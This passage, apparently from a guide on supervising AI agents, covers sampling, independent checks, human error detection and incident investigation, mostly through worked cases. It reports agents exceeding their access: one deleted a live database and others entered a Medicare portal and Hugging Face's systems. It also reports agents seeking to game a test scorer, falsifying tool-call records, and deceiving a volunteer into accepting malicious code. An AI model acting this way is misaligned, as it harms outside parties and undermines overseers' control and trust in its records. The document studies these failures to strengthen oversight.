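Random sampling is better for estimating how often the agent gets routine work wrong, such as the accounting code it gives each invoice. Suppose a share p of a large batch is faulty and a reviewer checks n items at random. Each item has a chance of 1 − p of being sound. The chance that all n are sound, so that she misses every fault in the batch, is about

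(1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, the formula gives the middle column of this table. The last column assumes that the reviewer recognises only half the faults she looks at, which has the same effect as halving p.

| Items checked | Chance of missing every fault | Chance if she recognises only half |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% |

The formula is approximate because she doesn't check the same item twice. The error is small if the batch is much larger than the sample. In a batch of 400 items with four faults, a sample of 100 would miss all four about 31% of the time, not the 37% the formula gives.

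If Calder checks 300 invoices carefully and finds no fault, she can reasonably say the fault rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% she would have found at least one fault about 95% of the time. But if the company handles 5,000 invoices a year, a rate just under 1% means nearly 50 faulty ones. That may be tolerable if the faults are wrong accounting codes, but it would be alarming if they were payments to criminals.

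The agent must not choose the sample, since it could pick its best work. The first 40 entries would also be a poor sample, because they all come from the start of the run and the agent may make different mistakes later.

### What makes a check independent

The email that gave Harbor Line's new bank account also gave a new phone number. If a criminal wrote the email, they will answer that phone and confirm the account. Calder should instead call a number from the original contract or an old invoice, because that number did not come from the email.

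A check is independent if it uses different evidence from the agent's or a different judge. Asking the agent whether it is sure about Harbor Line meets neither condition.

Running the same model again is only a little better. The second run has the same training, and if it also gets the same instructions and email, it may accept the email as genuine for the same reason. Suppose an agent accepts a false change of bank details one time in ten. If a second run's errors were unrelated to the first's, both would accept the change one time in a hundred. But if the second run repeats the first one's mistake 80% of the time, both accept it eight times in a hundred, compared with ten for a single run.

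A different model may make the same mistakes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to powerful computers. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with another company's model and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

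The agents had their own reviewer, a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper. It never accepted either paper, but it mostly returned a "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the authors gave. It noticed many of the same faults but mixed them in with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also consulted outside AI reviewing tools. When the tools' reviews disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. A supervisor should therefore see the result of every check, not just the agent's account of it.

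The study covered only two papers. The human graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way. The study also includes some encouraging evidence for AI checks. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five.

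An AI checker's accuracy seems to depend heavily on what it looks at. In one set of tests in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the best AI judge scored 0.54 at telling real success from false claims of it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was partly because the judges took long, complicated activity as a sign of success. Yang and colleagues got much better results from a tool that compares each claim with the agent's records and looks for known kinds of error. The tool caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to find any. About 9% of the tool's alarms were false.

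Even a perfect tool of that kind would not have protected Calder. The agent said it had paid the matched invoices, and the records support this. But they cannot show whether the new account belongs to Harbor Line, so somebody has to phone to check.

A judge's independence also depends on who can overrule the judge. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval for the published post. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. At the travel company, a clerk who calls Harbor Line needs to be able to get the payment cancelled, even if the finance director is proud of the agent.

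### How well people find errors

Calder's own judgement may be unreliable too. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent wrote correct code. At other times its code had either a fault that a hidden set of checks exposed or a silent fault that passed them. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the silent fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

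For Calder, adding up the six payments would be a general check, because the total is the same whether or not the account is false. Comparing the account with the invoice is a diagnostic check, because a false account would probably give a different result. Before each check, she can ask what she would expect to see if the agent had made a mistake.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people looked for errors in an agent's work. They missed small errors that had a large effect on the result when they used a display that listed every step with summaries in between. A new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

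This raises a doubt about the operating picture, which also lists unchecked assumptions. Although people in the study were checking answers to questions, and Calder has the advantage of knowing the suppliers, the company shouldn't assume that a clearer page leads to better decisions. It could test this by adding a few false bank changes to practice runs and counting how many its reviewers catch.

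Laboratory results may not carry over to an office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Real reviewers may know the work better than study participants, but they also have other things to do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Partway through, the company set out to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

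| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while approving twice as many without comment. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, but the record doesn't show whether it did.

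The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it, so other companies may have a different experience.

It is less clear that people neglect AI-written work in particular. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared open-source projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed changes with traces of AI less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed them. Perhaps the work of people who use AI most gets less review anyway.

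Automated reviewers may not relieve the pressure either. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up.

A company choosing an agent should therefore ask how much human review it needs, as well as how often it succeeds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer could not have guessed from the accuracy figures that the first system would need about a third more review.

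*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from the outputs alone and should supervise agents as they work. An absent supervisor can't do that, so there is good reason to put a checkpoint before any payment to a changed account. On her return, she can also check the evidence behind the output, as Calder does by opening the original invoice.

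### Accept, correct, reverse or escalate

By 10:15 nobody at Harbor Line has answered the old number. Calder still doesn't know whether the new account is genuine, but she can decide without knowing. She can cancel the payment, send it again on Thursday and still meet Friday's deadline. If she lets it go through and the account is false, the company may lose $18,400. Even if she puts the chance of fraud at only 5%, the expected loss is $920, far more than the cost of the few minutes it takes to resend the payment.

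She accepts the other five payments, because their accounts match both the invoices and earlier payments. She corrects her instruction to the agent and reverses the change to Harbor Line's record. She also reports the email to the company's security staff, who can check whether other people received similar ones.

Before the agent starts, the company should name in the authority record the person to whom problems will be escalated. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* describes a 2025 survey by Asana, a maker of work-management software, in which a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK said they had no idea whom to contact when a problem with AI arose.

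Calder's record of the review might look like this:

| Item | What she checked | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Five payments, $46,500 | Amount, order and account, against the invoices and earlier payments | Accept. Everything matches. |
| Harbor Line payment, $18,400 | The same, and two calls to the number in the contract | Reverse. The account differs from the invoice and nobody has confirmed it. Cancelled at 10:17. |
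| Harbor Line supplier record | The email and the previous details | Reverse. Old account and phone number restored until Harbor Line confirms the change. |
| Email of 24 November | The sender's address and the timing | Escalate to the security team as possible fraud. |
| Instruction to the agent | Her permission to update supplier records | Correct. No changes to bank details without a phone call. |
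| Two unmatched invoices due Friday | Amounts and due dates | Escalate to the purchasing clerk, who can find the orders. |
| 27 scheduled invoices, three other unmatched invoices and all accounting codes | Nothing yet | No decision. She will check the scheduled payments this afternoon. |

The reasons are as important as the decisions. If Harbor Line complains about the late payment, Calder can show that she had a good reason to cancel it, even if the new account was genuine. Without the last row, a colleague might assume that she had checked everything.

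### What a signature vouches for

Calder signs the record at 10:22 to show that she has dealt with the urgent payments, but her director might take the signature to mean that the night's work is correct. They should agree on what a signature means before anything goes wrong. The most sensible rule is that a reviewer vouches only for what she examined and her judgement of it.

| What the reviewer did | What her signature means | What it does not mean |
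|---|---|---|
| Full review | She compared every state-changing action with the authority and with evidence other than the agent's report, and found the result acceptable. | That no error remains |
| Sampling | She examined the stated items, chosen at random, and found the stated number of faults. She considers the likely fault rate acceptable for this kind of work. | That any particular unexamined item is correct |
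| Reading a summary | She read the summary, saw nothing that required action and accepted the risk of relying on it. | Anything about whether the summary is true |

Even a full review cannot guarantee a correct result, as the people who confidently missed silent faults showed. A reviewer who checked carefully and still missed something has not signed falsely, but one who read only the agent's closing message and signed for a full review has signed falsely, even if every payment was correct.

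If Calder checks 300 of 5,000 accounting codes and one of the other 4,700 is wrong, her signature was still honest. She may have to explain why a sample was enough for accounting codes, but she would have no good explanation for checking only a sample of payments to new bank accounts.

Reading only a summary can be reasonable when mistakes would do little harm and be easy to undo, such as when an agent has sorted old files into folders. The person who signs is accountable for choosing such a light review. She can limit what her signature vouches for, but she still has her duties as the supervisor who set the task, and the company still has its duties to the people affected.

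Most software offers a single "approve" button for all three cases. It should instead prompt the reviewer to write what she checked, and fill in other details, such as which records she opened, from the log. Calder's entry could read: "Six payments checked in full. Scheduled invoices and accounting codes not checked." This takes ten seconds to write, and the next reader knows where to start.

Yang and colleagues recommend that a responsible reviewer verify the evidence an automated checker points to, and keep the authority over decisions such as security sign-off. That authority has to include the right to refuse to sign, or to sign off on less than the manager wanted. A company that asks for a full review also has to allow time for one. At five minutes for each of the 46 changes, a full review would have taken Calder almost four hours, and she had two and a half.

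## Reconstructing events and answering for them after a failure

Ruth Calder cancelled the Harbor Line payment thirteen minutes before the bank would have released it. Other mistakes are discovered only after they have hurt somebody. Suppose two women named Maria Costa have tickets for the same noon flight. At 03:04 the travel company's agent, instructed to remove duplicate bookings, treats them as one passenger and cancels a ticket. The company finds out at 09:40, when one of the women phones from the airport.

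It now has to get her onto a plane and find out what went wrong. It can work through seven steps:

1. Stop the agent. The company should withdraw its credentials as well as close its session, in case it has handed work to other agents.
2. Preserve the records. Someone has to copy the log, the agent's files and the affected bookings, and suspend automatic deletion.
3. Build a timeline from every system the agent touched, using one clock.
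4. Connect each state-changing action to an authorisation: the instruction that called for it, the permission that allowed it and any approval the rules required.
5. Tell the people affected what happened and what the company does not yet know.
6. Repair the harm.
7. Change the agent's authority before it runs again.

The steps overlap. A clerk should start looking for a seat for Costa at once, while an engineer copies the log. But nobody should restart the agent or clean up its files until the copy is complete. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents in an evaluation had taken over one of its internal systems. It took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials the same day.

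The fourth step helps establish who has to explain what. If the harness let the agent cancel tickets but no instruction called for it, whoever set the permissions has to explain why. If an instruction did call for it, the manager who wrote that instruction has to defend her wording. If the log lacks an approval that the rules required, the investigator should write "not recorded", because somebody may have given the approval by phone.

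### What an investigator needs to see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts accident investigation methods from aviation and other dangerous industries. It identifies three kinds of cause. System factors come from how people trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the agent's task, tools and available information. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the paper does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

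The agent could have gone wrong with Costa's ticket in any of those four ways. It may never have opened the second booking. It may have opened it but treated the different date of birth as a typing error. It may have noted that the bookings could belong to two people and cancelled anyway. Or it may have correctly identified a duplicate and then sent the wrong booking reference. A rule that the agent must ask when it is unsure would help in the third case but not the fourth.

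To tell these apart, an investigator needs the three kinds of information that Ezell and colleagues identify:

| Information | What it could settle about the ticket | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log, including what each tool returned | Whether the agent received both dates of birth | The travel company, or the developer if it hosts the agent |
| System documentation and access | Whether a recent update changed how the agent handles duplicates | The developer |
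| Tool information, including errors and the state before and after | Whether the booking system returned an incomplete record | The booking system's operator |

The second row matters most when the investigator wants to rerun the task. Suppose the agent cancels the wrong ticket in 10 of 50 reruns, but in only one of 50 when the booking system displays dates of birth beside the names. The lack of dates of birth on the original display probably contributed to the mistake. This test needs the same model version and settings, so it may become impossible once the developer retires that version.

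Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, which would be extended if an investigation begins and set longer from the start if the agent has access to something like a bank account. This is little help to a company that first suspects a problem after the initial period has ended.

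### PocketOS and the agent's confession

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which serves car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April. A news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th. An investigator who searched only the logs for the 25th could miss the deletion.

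In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that the company had created the access token only to add and remove web domains. The agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane says that Railway, the hosting company, gave no warning that the token could also delete live data, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone had known this.

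Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He points out that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system treated it like any other authenticated command. But he concedes much of Crane's case. The token had the widest access Railway offers. A narrower type existed, but the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A customer who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's request took effect immediately.

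These admissions are good evidence because Railway had a reason not to make them. They also show that it played a substantial part in the failure. The 48-hour delay on the website shows that Railway already knew people delete things by mistake, and software can do the same. Abdelwahab explains that the delay was missing because customers' scripts relied on the old behaviour, but that is a weak reason for leaving it out.

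Crane's company was careless to keep a powerful token where an agent could find it, although not knowing how much the token could do partly excuses it. The responsibility of Cursor, which made the agent product, and Anthropic, which trained the model, is harder to judge. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's records could show the request but not the reason for it. The harness log would show whether the model's instructions included Crane's safety rules at the time, what error the agent had met, and whether Cursor's software asked anyone to approve the command.

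The agent's "confession" that it had guessed and broken its rules cannot replace that log. The model wrote it in response to text that included news of the deletion and a demand to account for it. Such text is likely to produce an apology that lists the broken rules, whatever caused the deletion. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts does not always match the process behind its actions, and an explanation written afterwards deserves less trust.

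The confession also doesn't fully explain the cause. An agent that breaks a rule against destructive commands does little harm if its token covers only web domains, and the agent could not have explained Railway's design. An investigator can still use the confession for leads. If the agent wrote that it assumed the data belonged to a test system, she could check what the hosting company's software had shown it about that data. She should record the answer as a finding only if the log supports it.

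Railway repaired the damage without needing a long investigation. It recovered the data from its off-site disaster backups and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. Crane had believed the ordinary backups were gone. Abdelwahab said the deletion had made them look unavailable on Railway's website, and that Railway now delays deleting backups too. Tom's Hardware said the post appeared to admit some culpability, which is a fair reading, although Abdelwahab presents most of it as product improvement.

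### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching Australian medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. With the later public events added, the timeline in Australian time is:

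| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally. |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff first see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability. |
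| 24 September | The Australian public learns of the breach. |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary inquiry. |

Most reports date the access to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States, although it was already the 19th in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from 18 June until OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, but this mixes an American start date with an Australian end date. The gap was 83 days on either country's calendar.

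For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted it to review what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs, and it found the incident during that review. It then did not tell the agency for at least 29 more days. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

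Waiting for certainty before warning an agency has some merit, since a false alarm wastes the agency's time and a vague one may frighten the public. But the delay also leaves the agency less time to save its evidence. If Services Australia kept its server logs for 90 days, for example, the entries for 19 June would have disappeared on 17 September, a week after the email. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency save its logs and start fixing the vulnerability while OpenAI continued investigating.

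The agency lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A company that believes its agent has entered a government system should phone someone and confirm that they understood, but an agency should also have a route for urgent reports that does not depend on a daily check.

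Without OpenAI's records, Australia might never have known that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said in an email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

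OpenAI's published account was less complete than what it had told the agency. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted on 24 September that the published account did not corroborate Albanese's statement that the agent had written files to an internal server, but OpenAI had told the agency about the test file two weeks earlier. Anyone who relied on the published account would have thought this settled fact was still in dispute.

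SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) shows that OpenAI had apologised by 29 September. The hearing on 6 October added a forum in Bovens's sense, where politicians could question the company in person. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon said that OpenAI "should have handled our responsibilities better" and had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

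Kwon called the breaches accidental, and his most specific admission was about the company's response to them. He promised immediate notice in future, more monitoring during training and a review of agents' testing back to November 2025. The inquiry can hold OpenAI to those promises, but it would still need the agent's instructions and the permissions OpenAI gave the agent to judge whether the company should have foreseen the access.

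### What outsiders could establish about Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July 2026. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems and contacted Hugging Face because it had found some of that company's credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been. This was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

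OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied a much broader set after they pointed out how incomplete the first one was.

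They tested the new set's coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they believed they had seen slightly over 90% of it. Any company could test its own log the same way, by starting from effects in the outside world and checking that each has an entry.

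The transcripts gave the start and end of each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also found that agents had falsified the record of at least one tool call in over 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better hidden tampering. The copy of the message board was made after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

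Even imperfect records changed the explanation of the attack. After Hugging Face published its own findings, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test in the company's datasets. METR and Redwood, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended, so they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them. This suggests that one cause was OpenAI's setting highly persistent agents to work on broken tasks, which Hugging Face could not have found in its own logs.

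The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents were not independent judges, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysing agent's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysing agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR says its researchers checked what they could by hand but probably missed other errors.

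OpenAI also limited the inquiry. It defined the period, could remove non-public information from the published report, and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies. METR says that it and OpenAI agreed on wording for the redactions, and that the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

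As a result, outsiders examined the agents' conduct far more closely than the staff's. The most important human decision may have come on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The public knows about this only from OpenAI's report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and planned to centralise how it handles incidents.

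A fuller inquiry would examine why the model behaved as it did and whether OpenAI's remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of this kind but accepts that they could take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts first. The lawsuits against OpenAI may reveal more, but the timing will depend on the courts.

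### An hour to contain, three days to notice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

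On 28 July a security alert flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unauthorised actions. It told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had approached. AISI published its findings on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

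An hour is fast, but AISI counts it from the alert. The agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. The table shows separately how long each organisation took to notice and how long it took to tell those affected.

| Incident | Time until the organisation noticed | Further time until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
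| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days | 1 day |
| AISI's test | Up to 3 days | At most 7 days for GitHub |

The first column depends mainly on monitoring and the second on decisions. In the second column, OpenAI was quick with Hugging Face and slow with Australia, although Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI needed its help. The Medicare incident had also ended weeks before OpenAI found it, which may have made a quick warning seem less important than it was.

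OpenAI's alert of 27 June is probably the best comparison with AISI's hour for containment. Both organisations received a warning while agents were still running. AISI stopped everything, while OpenAI let the run continue and took the affected system offline eight days later, after it had failed. The choice was easier for AISI because its staff quickly found malicious code on a public website, whereas OpenAI's alert concerned activity inside its own network. AISI also had far fewer agents. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents in July found a different route.

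Still, a company loses little by pausing and restarting an evaluation. It can decide in advance that on-call staff may stop any run after a security alert, and that anyone who wants the run to continue must give a reason. The company would then have a record of that reason if the decision to continue turned out badly.

AISI was fairly frank about its own part. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It has since decided to require staff to justify internet access for each test, and to add monitoring that can block actions as they happen. This is AISI's own account, though it was arranging a review by METR.

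### When each log covers one part of the work

Maria Costa's cancellation passed through the travel company, the booking platform and the airline. As with the Harbor Line payment, each organisation's log can look correct on its own. The mistake was the word "duplicate", which the agent supplied and nobody else had reason to question.

Railway was the platform that received the request to delete PocketOS's data, and its system could not distinguish an agent from a routine script using the same token. If the request had carried an identifier for the agent's run, Railway could have applied a stricter rule, and both companies could have found the matching entries in minutes. The identifier would not have to disclose the agent's instructions or any customer's data.

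Investigators can also check one organisation's logs against another's. Suppose the harness recorded seven requests to the booking platform overnight, and the platform recorded nine from the same account. Either two requests bypassed the harness or somebody else was using the account. An investigator with only the harness's seven entries and their hashes could not discover the discrepancy.

The check works only if someone asks for the other log before it expires. The companies should agree in their contract how long each will keep its records, whom to phone in an emergency and how quickly each must hand over the entries for a disputed action. A joint timeline needs one person to maintain it, and the natural choice is someone at the company whose agent acted, because that company holds the instruction the agent was given. That company also has the most to hide, so the others should keep their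 own copies and be able to add corrections.

Contracts don't help when the affected party has no agreement with the agent's operator. Services Australia had no agreement with OpenAI about agents in its portal, and the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had none with AISI. Such outsiders depend on the operator to come forward. METR also found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged some files through outside services, so part of the record was held by companies that may not have known what they were storing.

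Ezell and colleagues doubt that voluntary disclosure is enough. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news articles and submissions, which seldom include logs, and developers have little incentive to publish embarrassing findings. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but an office agent's cancellation of one ticket is very unlikely to count as one.

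### People who cannot see any log

When PocketOS lost its database, the rental firms that used it temporarily lost recent reservations and customer records, according to Particle News, and staff rebuilt what they could from payment receipts and emails. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to the AI Incident Database. A traveller who arrived to find no car would have complained to the rental firm. She had probably never heard of PocketOS, Railway or Cursor, and the clerk may have known no more than she did about the companies involved.

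Costa may likewise blame the airline, and even if she suspects an agent, she does not know which company used it. An Australian government agency with a round-the-clock security centre learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI told it. An individual has far less chance of finding out.

The company that used the agent therefore has to start the process. It could send Costa a message like this:

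> At 03:04 today an AI agent working for us cancelled your ticket by mistake. We are holding a seat for you on the 14:20 flight at no extra cost. We do not yet know why this happened and will write again by Friday. Helen Marsh is responsible for the agent's work. Please call her on the number below and quote action 7741. If you disagree with her decision, our customer director will review it.

The action number lets Marsh find the entry without asking Costa to explain how the company's systems work. The second reviewer matters because Marsh may have written the instruction that caused the mistake. Few agent systems seem to provide for such a challenge, judging by the public documents Shi and DiFranzo reviewed.

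A company should notify people whenever an agent changes something they own, have booked or are entitled to. It should send the notice when the agent acts, whether or not anyone thinks the agent made a mistake. If the company notified people of every action that concerned them, most would soon ignore the messages. If the agent's cancellation had triggered an automatic message at 03:04, Costa might have read it at breakfast instead of finding out at the airport.

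When the person harmed is a customer's customer, the companies in between have to pass on the notice. AISI could not easily have contacted the people its agent approached on GitHub, so it worked through GitHub, which could. Similarly, PocketOS could have given each rental firm a list of the missing reservations and a short explanation to pass on. This works only if every company in between is willing to pass on bad news about a supplier.

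In some disputes, the log will be missing or only the company will be able to read it. Costa might say that the agent cancelled her seat upgrade too, and the company might have no record of an upgrade. If the sum is small, the company should usually accept a plausible claim, because it decided what to log without her input. Some people will take advantage of that rule, but paying a few false claims may cost less than investigating every claim. For a large claim, someone outside the company should examine the records and tell Costa what they found, without showing her other passengers' data.

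The hardest cases are those in which the person harmed sees no sign that anything went wrong. If an agent sorts job applications overnight and wrongly ranks one near the bottom, the applicant receives the same rejection as every other unsuccessful applicant. If the employer told her that an agent took part in the decision, she would at least know that a record exists, but she would still have no particular reason to suspect a mistake. The employer has to look for such mistakes itself, by having a person review a random sample of the rejected applications, and then contact the applicants it finds it has wronged.
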